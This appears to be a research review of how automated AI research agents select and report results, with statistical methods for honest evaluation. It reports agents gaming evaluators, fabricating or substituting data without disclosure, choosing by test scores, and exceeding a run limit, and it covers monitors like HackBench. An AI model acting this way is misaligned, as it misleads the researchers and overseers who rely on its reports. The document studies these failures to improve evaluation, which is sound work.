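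People made the final selection, and the team acknowledged that held-out scores informed their choice. The best two programs, one from each agent, were practically tied at 0.0793 and 0.0796, and the team deployed the better one. They describe it as about ten times better than the hand-built program it replaced, which scored 0.760. But a single missed rejection accounted for 0.5 of the old program's score, and without that error the new program would be closer to three times better.

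### Evaluators that programs can fool

An agent can influence a score even without planted shortcuts or printed answers. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected exploits from agents doing machine-learning research and sorted them into eight types. The table groups these types by what the agent changes.

| What the agent changes | What it does |
|---|---|
| Results | Makes up or duplicates results, or submits recycled work as new |
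| Scoring code | Alters the evaluator or software that it depends on |
| Use of data | Trains or selects models with held-out data |
| Task | Replaces the intended data, model or evaluation with an easier one |
| Report | Leaves out unfavourable outcomes |
| Only its own program | Fits known features of the test set, or games the way the score is measured |

File permissions can prevent some of these but not the last kind, because the program itself causes the problem. AlphaEvolve can't modify its evaluator, yet mathematicians who used it often found programs that exploited the scoring function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* studied 11 mathematicians using AlphaEvolve across more than 2,300 experiments. One mathematician found that a program had returned a new type of list with its own definition of length, so the evaluator measured the wrong thing.

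A second AI agent checked each experiment for known loopholes before it started, but new ones still appeared. One participant said that in many cases when an experiment seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes such exploits as frequent but doesn't count them.

An agent may also get to choose the test. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two systems that carry out a research project and write a paper about it. They asked the systems to pick four of 20 datasets designed to range from easy to extremely hard. When the list gave no published scores, The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly from the five difficulty levels. When the list included the best known result for each dataset, 47% of the system's choices came from the easiest level. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets in the list,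 which is arbitrary but doesn't favour high scores.

Sometimes the systems replaced the test. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, which should limit accuracy to about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four of 20 runs. It had taken a subset of the data or made up its own, and it didn't always disclose this in its papers, so a person who read only the paper could have believed a false score. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had looked at the test labels, and they think the systems favour quick ways to a good result.

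Another AI model can read the agent's log and look for exploits, but this catches only some of them. Li and colleagues built HackBench from 169 logs of research runs, each containing at least one exploit. The original agent produced the exploits in 41 logs, and a language model inserted them afterwards in the other 128. The median log has 264 commands, only one of which belongs to the exploit.

The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the offending commands in an average log, and 70% of the commands it flagged were actual offenses. Finding the exact command is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so these figures may understate how useful a monitor would be for detecting that a hack occurred. But every log in the test contains a hack, so the results don't show how often a monitor would flag a log that contains none.

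Li and colleagues also found that agents rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly forbade it, so the researchers had to insert most of the exploits themselves. This seems to conflict with BAITBENCH, where the warning had only a weak effect. One possible reason is that faking results or altering an evaluator is plainly cheating, while using a pattern in the training data can look like good modelling. The two studies also used different agents and tasks, so nobody can yet say which difference matters.

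### Systems that choose by the wrong score

In the last form of self-selection, the agent makes the final choice. A common worry is that it will pick whichever result looks most impressive. Luo and colleagues tested this with the part of each system that decides which experiment to pursue or report. They selected five candidates from each of 20 projects, ranked from best to worst on training and validation data. In the normal condition, the test scores followed the same ranking. In the other, the researchers reversed them, so the candidate that did worst on the training and validation data had the best test score.

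The table shows how often each system picked each candidate in 200 trials per condition.

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, normal | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, normal | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Second to fourth | 20.5% | 46.5% | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Only the test scores changed, so both systems must have used them. This means the chosen candidate's test score is no longer a fair estimate, just as when a search picks a winner on its search set. Using the test scores doesn't necessarily lead to a worse choice, since they carry information about quality, but it is a mistake to report the same score afterwards as if it came from untouched data.

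The AI Scientist v2 also failed a simpler check. About half the time, it chose a program that did worst on training and validation data and best on the test, a pattern that should make a careful researcher suspect an error. These 2025 systems used older models, so a current agent might catch such errors more often.

Readers would have trouble spotting this kind of selection from the finished paper. When Luo and colleagues gave a language model only the paper, it identified 32% of the cases of biased selection. It identified 67% when they also gave it the logs and code, and its false alarm rate barely changed.

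### Final submissions in machine-learning competitions

A fixed rule can also lead to a poor choice. In MLE-bench, agents enter past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, and the benchmark ranks their final submissions against those of the human entrants. An agent typically writes many programs and submits the one with the highest validation score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe an experiment with AIRA-dojo, an earlier agent, in which researchers chose the final program by its test score instead. This raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

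The agents had therefore already written better programs than the ones they submitted. But no real selection method could gain the full 9 to 13 points, because choosing the highest of many test scores partly selects for luck on the test set, and that part of the gain would disappear on new data.

The validation scores were also unreliable. Agents reported their own scores, bugs could inflate them, and different random splits of the data made some programs look better than others. AIRA2 scores every candidate on the same hidden data and uses a separate hidden 10% only for the final choice. Its average rank rose from the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72, whereas earlier agents had stopped improving or got worse within a day. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the apparent overfitting in the earlier work was mainly evaluation noise.

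AIRA2 uses a rule to make the final choice, so its success is not evidence that the agent has good judgement. It suggests that when picking the highest score leads to bad choices, better measurement can fix much of the problem without any judgement. AIRA2 also changed how its agents work and gave them more computing power, so the new selection method explains only part of its rank.

### Do models favour their own work?

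An agent that chooses by judgement has to recognise quality that the score doesn't capture, but models may favour their own work. Prasad and colleagues checked for a version of this bias, because their two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were also among the agents under test. Neither was significantly more lenient towards agents from its own model family (the estimated effects were −0.8 points for the Claude judge and +2.5 for the GPT judge). A third judge, from a family with no agent in the study, labelled 59.5% of runs as hacking, close to the original 57.1%.

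That is reassuring about accusations of cheating, but it doesn't test whether a model prefers its own program to an equally good rival. In AutoTTS, such a preference would apply equally to all five controllers because Claude Code wrote them all. It could still bias the agent's judgement if the agent had to decide whether its controller was better than ASC or Parallel-Probe. An agent might also favour its latest version, or the one with the most convincing explanation.

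### The case for letting the agent choose

A rule that picks the highest-scoring program uses only the score, so it will keep one that wins because of a bug, a memorised answer or a few lucky problems, even if anyone who read the code would reject it. An agent can read every candidate and its traces in minutes, and could notice that a controller's lead comes from one question or that a threshold fits a single unusual branch.

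How much the agent's judgement could help depends on how noisy the score is. Suppose, as an invented example, that one controller is truly 2 points more accurate than another, and the two get different results on a tenth of the problems. If a coin flip settles ties, choosing by score would pick the better controller about 64% of the time with 30 problems and about 86% of the time with 300. An agent whose judgement was right 70% of the time would therefore choose better than the score with 30 problems and worse with 300. The search set in AutoTTS has just 30 problems, so judgement has more room to help there than on a large benchmark.

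The best evidence that a model's judgement can improve a loop comes from the AutoBenchmark experiments of Li and colleagues. An agent built benchmarks for other AI agents and revised them over ten rounds. It tried to make those agents score low, since that meant a harder benchmark. Broken or impossible tasks also produce low scores, so a language model reviewed each version for validity, correctness, feasibility and usefulness, and gave an overall verdict. A version that failed any of these checks couldn't become the basis for the next.

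In one run, the fifth version had the lowest score so far, 47.4, but the reviewer judged it infeasible. The loop went back to the third version and, in the eighth round, produced one that scored 43.5 and passed every check. Elsewhere, the reviewer found two faults that would not have been apparent from the scores. Answers were leaking into files that the test-takers could read, and a source file contained only a website's home page, not the book chapter the agent had cited.

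These are specific faults that a person could verify. But Li and colleagues don't compare the results with a loop that ignored the reviewer, so we can't tell how much the rejections improved the final benchmark. The same model, Muse Spark 1.1, also built the benchmark and reviewed it. It did reject its own work, but it could have missed faults that it was also prone to make.

Agents have caught faults in the test as well. In the Quran study, Claude Code and Codex both flagged the same recording as mislabeled and declined to fit it. A person checked the recording and corrected the label. Choosing the program with the highest score would have favored one that reproduced the mistake.

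An agent may notice a fault and not act on it. Prasad and colleagues used another model to look for signs of awareness in the runs that both judges had called hacks. Six of the seven agents had recognised the shortcut or questioned their method in at least 88% of their hacked runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned whether the shortcut was valid in 35% of its hacked runs but still submitted the program. The agents' instructions were to get the best score, with no reward for rejecting a suspicious result. A separate agent whose job is to find reasons to reject a candidate might make better use of what it notices, as the reviewer in AutoBenchmark did.

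The agent may also be wrong about how its own program works. Claude Code described the trend requirement as central to the AutoTTS controller, although it almost never affects when the controller stops. If the agent had chosen between controllers by comparing such descriptions, it could have picked one for a mechanism that had almost no effect.

Even experts can find it hard to separate luck from quality. One mathematician who used AlphaEvolve couldn't tell whether a winning program was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". Some participants let the search run longer to see whether related programs also did well, or whether a simpler version appeared. Li and colleagues mention a similar case, in which the evaluation group METR studied agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Some of the gains came from freezing the model's weights or stopping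 the moment it reached the target. METR needed the task's human maintainer to separate these brittle gains from real improvements.

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which would give an agent a finished list of candidates with their code, traces and scores, let it pick one, and compare its pick with the top-scoring candidate on new problems. Each comparison would take little compute in the AutoTTS replay environment, but one search with five controllers yields only one choice, so a useful answer would take many searches.

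## How to choose and report the final candidate

Choosing the final candidate and measuring its performance require separate sets of problems. The steps below are roughly in the order a team would take them. Most require few resources compared with the search, except for large held-out sets and repeated searches.

A team also has to decide whether to report the quality of the best-scoring candidate or of the procedure that found it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction. The quality of the procedure is the average performance, on new problems, of what it returns when rerun. Someone using the AutoTTS controller needs to know how good that controller is, which a careful held-out test can measure. A researcher who wants to run the same loop on another task needs to know how good the procedure is, and measuring that takes several searches.

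### Eleven improvements without integrity checks

*Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (Suwannik, 2026) shows how hard results are to interpret when most of these steps are missing. Suwannik gave Claude Code a published paper from each of eleven fields, including bioinformatics and network security. Its one-paragraph instructions were to choose a metric and a dataset, reproduce the paper's result, and improve on it within 20 runs, stopping at the first success. Claude Code reported an improvement in all eleven cases, each within a working day.

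Suwannik acknowledges that the prompt said nothing about integrity checks. Nobody audited the code line by line or ran it outside Claude Code. Several of the comparisons were also weak:

- In network security, the original simulator was proprietary. The comparison set results from a simplified substitute on 50 networks against the paper's results on 200.
- In graph learning, Claude Code had not beaten the baseline after 20 runs, so it ignored the limit and continued to 38. Its improvement came from replacing the paper's method with a different one.
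- In pattern mining, it compared its program with an older method, because that method beat the paper's own on the chosen dataset.

Stopping at the first success can also select a candidate that was only lucky. Suppose every attempt is exactly as good as the baseline but has a 10% chance of scoring higher by luck. The chance that at least one attempt scores higher is 88% after 20 attempts and 98% after 38. Luck can't explain the largest reported gains, such as a 193-fold speed-up in combinatorial optimisation, but an unfair baseline or a faster program that gives wrong answers could, so someone other than the agent needs to check for both.

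### Before the first round

The team should write down its selection rule before anyone sees a score. The rule should name the search set, the number of rounds, the measure used to choose the winner, and how much accuracy the team would give up for a given reduction in tokens. For a search like AutoTTS, the rule could be to choose the controller and β that use the fewest tokens among those within one point of the best AIME24 accuracy. Writing this down takes about an hour and prevents the team from choosing whichever rule makes the results look best.

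The selection rule must also specify how to break ties, which are common on small search sets. In three of Hu and Tang's ten MIPROv2 runs with 16 search problems, six to nine candidates tied for the top score. MIPROv2 kept the first, which was its starting program.

A written plan also protects researchers from being misled by their own early results. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, loops with 16 search problems lowered held-out accuracy on Banking77 by an average of 5.4 points over three runs. They wrote down the hypothesis that this loss was real, then ran eight new loops, and the average loss was 0.6 points.

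Next, the team puts the evaluator and the correct answers where the agent cannot reach them and has outside code do the scoring. A small server that accepts a program and returns its score is enough. PersonTTS already separates the roles this way. The setup takes some engineering time, and the agent loses its quick local tests. The team can make up for the lost tests by giving the agent practice problems whose scores don't count towards selection.

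The same server can log every submission automatically, which is more reliable than asking the agent to report its trials. Suwannik's prompt required a numbered script, results file and plan for each run, which is a convenient format, but the agent wrote all of these files itself. The log should also include preliminary searches and abandoned runs, because the amount by which luck is expected to raise the winner's score depends on the total number of trials.

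Results for each problem are more useful than averages because other researchers can use them to recalculate the uncertainty. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of methods by which models improve themselves, releases the number of samples drawn and the number correct for every model checkpoint and problem. Its released code recalculates every number and figure in the paper from these counts. The counts are also much easier to share than the full generated text, which takes up about 15 GB.

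### Rules for accepting a change

Many loops also decide in every round whether a new candidate replaces the current program. The usual rule, greedy acceptance, keeps the best new candidate whenever it scores higher. Many such gains are luck, so stricter rules seem likely to help, and Hu and Tang tested three of them.

The first is a calibrated threshold. A pilot run measures how much proposed changes really help, and the loop uses this to decide how large a measured gain has to be. In the simplest case, the threshold is

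*τ* = −*μe*²/*s*².

Here *μ* is the average true effect of a proposal, *s* is the spread of true effects, and *e* is the measurement noise. In the pilot for the small Qwen model on Banking77, later rewrites lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on average, with a spread of 5.1 points. A plausible noise level with 16 problems is 7.9 points, in which case the loop should accept a candidate only if it scores at least about 11 points higher. With 256 problems, the noise falls to about 2 points and the threshold to 0.7 points.

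The second rule, select-then-confirm, picks the best candidate on half of the search set and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half. The third is McNemar's test, a standard significance test that uses only the problems where two programs get different results.

The table shows the average gain in held-out accuracy, in points, from pre-registered runs with 16 search problems.

| Model and task | Greedy | Calibrated threshold | Select-then-confirm | McNemar's test |
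|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.8 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 14.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | −4.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

The calibrated threshold and select-then-confirm ended 2.1 and 1.6 points behind greedy acceptance on average, although differences of that size could be due to chance. McNemar's test avoided harm on Banking77 but missed most of the available gain on TREC.

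The threshold did improve accuracy on single decisions. When Hu and Tang drew fresh problems for each decision, greedy acceptance with 16 problems lowered accuracy by 0.47 points per decision on average, and the calibrated threshold raised it by 0.28. The benefit may disappear in whole runs because lock-in already makes the loop less likely to accept changes, so adding the threshold can make it reject real improvements.

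### PACE: betting on each problem

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a stricter test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test runs the new candidate and the current program on the same problems and counts only those that exactly one of them gets right. It keeps a score that starts at 1, grows by half each time only the candidate is right, and halves each time only the current program is right. The loop accepts the candidate once the score reaches 20.

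If the new candidate is no better, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds no matter when the test stops, so statisticians call the test "anytime-valid". An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if someone keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good.

| Problems only the current program solves | Problems only the new candidate must solve |
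|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 |

These requirements are hard to meet with small search sets. If two controllers get different results on only three of 30 AIME problems, neither can meet them.

The guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests 100 useless candidates could still accept up to five of them on average. It also assumes a fixed candidate and fresh problems, so it no longer holds if the loop first picks the best of several candidates or reuses the same problems from round to round, as Hu and Tang point out. Shawn treats the effect of reusing problems as a question to test by experiment.

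In Shawn's experiments, a separate language model proposed changes to the prompts of small Qwen models, and the loop tested them on 40 search problems. When no large improvement was available, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and a separate audit found that 72–100% of them didn't help. PACE made fewer than one change per run. When Shawn planted a harmful instruction whose removal brought a large gain, PACE and an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems both removed it and changed nothing else. With a milder handicap, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18.

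PACE therefore works well when real improvements are large and rare. Hu and Tang tried a similar betting test on TREC, where useful changes can come one after another. Over three runs with 16 search problems, the test accepted no changes, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points on average. With 64 problems, the test gained 16.0 points from three accepted changes in total, while greedy acceptance gained 17.8 points from 13. Giving up those 1.8 points would be worthwhile if a person had to review every change. If changes are easy to reverse, greedy acceptance with a larger search set looks like the better default, with strict measurement only at the end.

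### Freezing the winner and testing it once

After the last round, the team picks a winner using the written rule and freezes its code and settings. It then scores the winner and the starting program on the same set of problems, none of which were used in the search. Comparing the two scores shows how much the search improved on the starting program, whether the problems are easy or hard. If the team changes the winner after seeing the result, it needs new problems to test the changed version.

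Even a small set of untouched problems, called an audit set, can correct a misleading report. Hu and Tang compared several ways to estimate how much a loop had improved its program. The table shows the bias and typical error of each estimate, in points. Bias is the average error, and typical error is the root-mean-square error, which also counts errors that cancel out in the average.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Bias, 16 search problems | Typical error, 16 search problems | Typical error, 256 search problems |
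|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-set score | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 | 4.7 |
| Search-set score, reduced by the expected luck | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Audit set of 16 | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 12.3 |
| Audit set of 64 | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Audit set of 128 | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

An audit set removes the bias, but it has to be large to give a precise answer. For loops with 16 search problems, an audit set of 64 removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, using a tenth as many evaluations as the search (128). But the average true gain in those runs was only 6.2 points, so a single audit could still be wrong by nearly the whole gain. For loops with 256 search problems, the audit of 64 had a larger typical error than the loop's own score.

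A team with only one held-out set may want to use it more than once. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues designed the reusable holdout for this in 2015. The analyst never sees the held-out data directly, but asks an algorithm for figures such as a candidate's accuracy. The algorithm calculates each figure on both the training and held-out data. If the two results nearly agree, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget.

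While the budget lasts, the answers stay close to the true values with high probability, even if each question depends on earlier answers. The method assumes that the held-out problems are independent random draws and that the analyst learns about them only through the algorithm. The noise must also be large enough to hide the influence of any single problem. In a set of 30, that much noise would obscure the differences between good controllers, so the method is better suited to sets with thousands of problems.

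### SIREN: including the choice in the uncertainty

SIREN, a method from Zhang and colleagues, runs after the search ends. It takes a frozen shortlist of candidates and randomly splits a separate pool of problems into two halves. It uses the scores on one half to set each candidate's weight, then measures the weighted result on the other half. It repeats this for ten splits, averages the results, and calculates a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both choosing and scoring.

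Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN with eleven models on maths and law questions. Reporting the best candidate's score from the full pool overstated their reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

That comparison partly favours SIREN by design, because the reference value is based on SIREN's own way of choosing. In the main experiments, the weights SIREN gives candidates depend only weakly on their scores. If two candidates score 80% and 70%, SIREN weights them about 52% and 48% and reports roughly 75%. This is the right figure for someone who would pick between them almost at random, but a team that will use the 80% candidate needs an estimate for that candidate alone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps mix estimation error with differences between selection rules.

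For a large pool of problems, SIREN guarantees an approximately valid confidence interval for the performance of the frozen shortlist combined with its selection rule. The guarantee assumes that the pool is a random sample of the intended problems, that the search never used the pool, and that small changes in scores cause only small changes in the weights. The interval doesn't cover what another search would find. If a team has one finished controller, a single test on untouched problems is a simpler and more direct way to measure its performance.

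### How many held-out problems are enough

Suppose a new controller is truly 2 points more accurate than the old one, and the two get different results on 10% of problems. The new controller then solves 6% of problems that the old one misses, and the old one solves 4% that the new one misses. With *q* as the disagreement rate and Δ as the gain, the variance per problem is

*v* = *q* − Δ² = 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996.

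The standard error of the measured gain is √(*v*/*n*) for *n* problems. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% level, the true gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

*n* = 2.8² × 0.0996 / 0.02² ≈ 1,950.

With 1,950 problems, the team would expect about 117 wins and 78 losses. With the 60 held-out problems in AutoTTS, it would expect three or four wins and two or three losses, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

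| Disagreement rate | Problems for a 50% chance of detecting 2 points | Problems for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 480 | 970 |
| 10% | 960 | 1,950 |
| 20% | 1,920 | 3,920 |

AIME supplies 30 new problems a year, so collecting 1,950 would take 65 years. A team would have to combine many competitions or accept that it can detect only larger gains. AutoTTS used about 7.7 million tokens per problem to store 128 paths on each of four models. At that rate, 1,950 problems would take 15 billion tokens. Running only the controller and ASC live, on one model, would take roughly 2 billion.

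Averaging somewhat reduces the number of problems needed to detect a gain. AutoTTS averages the results on each problem over 64 draws and four models, so its differences are fractions and vary less than single right or wrong answers. If the average difference between two methods had a standard deviation of 15 points across problems, 60 problems would give a standard error of 1.9 points, and about 440 problems would be enough to detect a 2-point gain. The 15 points are an assumption, but anyone with the per-problem results could calculate the real figure.

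### Repeats, null comparisons and equal budgets

The team has to repeat the whole search to learn whether the loop would find another controller as good, because a held-out test of one controller, however precise, measures only that controller. At the rates AutoTTS reports, ten searches would cost about $400 and take about 27 hours, and all of them could use the same stored paths. The team should report the average and spread of the held-out results, since presenting only the best of the ten would bring back the winner's curse.

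A null comparison measures how large a gain the same procedure reports when there is no real gain to find. *Phantom Gains* applies this idea to self-training, and Hu and Tang summarise the paper as a warning that measured gains can be artifacts of the evaluation. Its own measurements of how often models refuse questions outside the training subject did not reproduce in repeat runs.

For a loop like AutoTTS, a team could shuffle the scores and traces given to the agent so that they no longer correspond to the code it wrote. If these searches produced controllers as good as those from real searches, the feedback would not be what made the search work. Each search with shuffled feedback takes as much compute as a real one.

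The winner also has to beat simple methods that get the same budget. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for automatic harness search. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the search didn't outperform simple test-time scaling with comparable feedback and compute, and its improvements carried over to held-out tasks only to a limited extent. But it beat the search baseline by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and by 11% on the games in EdgeBench. Whether the search is worthwhile therefore depends on the task, and an equal-budget comparison is needed to find out.

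For AutoTTS, this comparison should cover both running the controller and searching for it. At β = 0.5, the controller saves about 176,000 tokens per problem compared with ASC. Generating the AIME24 store took about 230 million tokens, so the controller has to run on roughly 1,300 problems to save that many, not counting the cost of the agent. That makes the search worthwhile for a widely used service but not for a single benchmark.

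Researchers should also tune the hand-written methods on the search set. Zheng and colleagues kept ASC at its original threshold of 0.95, while Claude Code could choose 24 constants based on AIME24 results. At a threshold of 0.9, ASC would stop after three identical answers instead of four, which could save tokens on easy questions. An ordinary optimiser could tune ASC and Parallel-Probe in the replay environment without model calls.

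### Reading the code and removing its parts

Someone other than the agent should read the winning program to check for stored answers, special cases and mistakes. This has to happen before the held-out test, because fixing a fault creates a new candidate. The time it takes depends on the length of the code, and a controller of a few hundred lines takes a few hours.

The team can then remove one mechanism at a time and rerun each version on the search problems. For the AutoTTS controller, the team would separately remove smoothed confidence, the extra steps for branches that agree, the dropping of branches, and the trend requirement. With replay, these tests take almost no compute. If a shorter version does as well under the written selection rule, the team should select it before anyone opens the held-out set. After that point, the team can still run tests to explain why the controller works.

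### How AutoTTS measures up

| Step | AutoTTS | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the selection rule beforehand | Unclear | The paper states the rule in different ways and doesn't say when the team fixed it |
| Keep the evaluator and answers out of reach | Missed | The agent works in the evaluator's code base, with only instructions to hold it back |
| Have outside code do the scoring | Met for official scores | The agent may also compare versions in its sandbox |
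| Log every trial | Partly met | The archive holds five rounds, but the paper gives no count of sandbox trials or preliminary searches |
| Freeze the winner | Met | The controller's code stays the same in all held-out tests |
| Test it once on untouched problems | Partly met | AIME25 and HMMT25 did not guide the selection, but the team scored more than the winner on them |
| Report the uncertainty | Missed | The results have no error bars or confidence intervals |
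| Repeat the whole search | Missed | The paper reports one search for each version of the loop |
| Compare with simple methods at equal cost | Partly met | Some curves match token budgets, but the hand-written methods had no comparable tuning |
| Read the code and remove its parts | Partly met | The paper publishes and describes the code but doesn't test its mechanisms separately |

The held-out test is the most important of these steps, and AutoTTS has a real one. However, Zheng and colleagues also plot held-out results for the controllers from all five rounds. This is harmless if they had already used their rule to choose the final controller, but the paper doesn't give the order of events.

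Information about the held-out sets could also have reached the search indirectly. The team had measured Parallel-Probe on both sets three months earlier, and several of that method's ideas appear in the AutoTTS prompt. The prompt also directs Claude Code to a folder of results and traces from the hand-written methods, without naming the datasets they cover. If the folder included AIME25 or HMMT25, the agent could have studied how branches behave on the held-out problems. Nothing in the paper shows that it did, and a list of the folder's contents would settle the question.

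These gaps weaken some of the paper's claims more than others. The token saving of about 70% over a 64-branch vote is so large and consistent across models that the missing error bars hardly matter. The 1.9-point accuracy gain at β = 1 is much less certain, because with only 60 problems and a single search, a gain of that size could be due to chance. The claim that the loop reliably discovers good controllers has the least support, since it rests on one successful run.

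Zheng and colleagues could fix several weaknesses with the reasoning paths they have already stored from the Qwen models. They could publish the results for each problem, calculate confidence intervals, tune the hand-written methods on AIME24 and test the controller's mechanisms one by one. Ten more searches would add about $400 in agent costs. Only a much larger held-out set would require substantial new compute.

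## What these loops show about automated AI research

AutoTTS automated the middle of a research project, the search for solutions, which took Claude Code 160 minutes. Zheng and colleagues chose the problem and built a way to test solutions before the search, and ran the final comparisons and wrote the paper after it.

### What Claude Code did and what people did

| Part of the project | Who did it |
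|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People |
| Defining the five actions and the score | People |
| Generating and storing the reasoning paths | People, using Qwen3 models |
| Dividing the problems into search and held-out sets | People |
| Setting constraints and giving design advice | People |
| Proposing and coding controllers | Claude Code |
| Testing controllers | Claude Code in its sandbox, and the evaluator for official scores |
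| Working out why a controller failed | Claude Code |
| Working out why the search failed | People |
| Choosing the final controller | A rule written by people |
| Running the held-out tests and writing the paper | People |

Claude Code could tell from a trace that a controller had stopped too early. But human researchers noticed that the search itself was going wrong and added the budget parameter β to fix it. Nobody tested whether an agent could have done the same.

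The replay environment gave Claude Code quick feedback on all its tasks, but people had no such feedback on their decisions. For example, to learn whether five actions are the right ones, a researcher has to run whole searches with different sets of actions. The paper doesn't say how many hours people spent on the project, so we can't tell from the $39.9 search cost how much of the work the agent replaced.

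### Designing environments instead of algorithms

Zheng and colleagues conclude that people should put their effort into designing environments and leave the algorithms to agents. They argue that an environment is reusable, so the human insight in it can compound.

PersonTTS gives this claim some support, because it ran searches for more than 100 user profiles in one environment. But it had to build that environment first, so it reused the idea behind AutoTTS more than AutoTTS's stored paths. The mathematical searches by Gideoni and colleagues also fit the claim, since rewriting a problem helped far more than changing the search method.

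However, the AutoTTS environment grew out of the team's earlier work on an algorithm, Parallel-Probe. The team took its method of storing paths from that work and also learned from it that early answers can mislead. Researchers who stopped designing algorithms might lose some of the knowledge they need to build good environments. No one has directly tested the claim by comparing researchers who build an environment with others who spend the same hours designing controllers by hand.

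The advice also depends on people being better than agents at designing environments. In their AutoBenchmark experiments, Li and colleagues varied how much direction people gave the agent that built the benchmarks. Working alone, the agent built a benchmark that was too easy to be useful, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 98.0 out of 100. The table shows Opus 5's scores when people gave the agent a topic, where a lower score means a harder benchmark.

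| Topic | One-sentence direction | Detailed direction and chosen sources |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism | 83.1 | 65.9 |
| Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 90.7 | 84.4 |

Detailed direction helped on both topics, but much more on the first. Each benchmark had only ten tasks. The agent working alone made a single attempt, on a topic it chose itself, so some of the difference from 98.0 may come from the topic.

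METR tested usefulness more directly in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful.

People still seem to be needed to design environments, though this may not last. Li and colleagues expect their results to change as models improve.

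### Agents that reduced alignment failures

In a much larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten problems from AI safety. Each was a kind of bad behaviour that benchmarks can measure, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) or compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. A separate evaluator scored the trained models, and the agents shared their results on a leaderboard.

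The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half of the gap to 1.0. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. A method that doesn't improve every benchmark score gets zero overall, which makes it harder to win by exploiting a single benchmark.

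Chen and colleagues first tested the top method from each leaderboard on a benchmark the agents had never seen. These methods beat the untrained model for all ten failures. For further tests, the researchers picked whichever of several leading methods did best on this benchmark, so the benchmark became part of the selection. They then tested the chosen method with Petri, an automated audit in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another in conversation. They had not used Petri results to choose the method, and the method reduced bad behaviour in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

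This is stronger evidence than AutoTTS provides because it covers ten problems and keeps a final test separate from selection. One weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and judged the audits, so the final test depended on another Claude model.

#### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the human ideas closed 20%.

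The agents could test and revise their ideas, which the researchers couldn't do, and the agents' score is the best from roughly 150 methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates the agents' score and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high. An error of that size couldn't explain the gap on deception, but the chance to revise might explain much of it.

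A whole search by coding agents can cost roughly as much as one untested idea from a human researcher. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, but the search takes far more hours. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the graphics processors and monitoring, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

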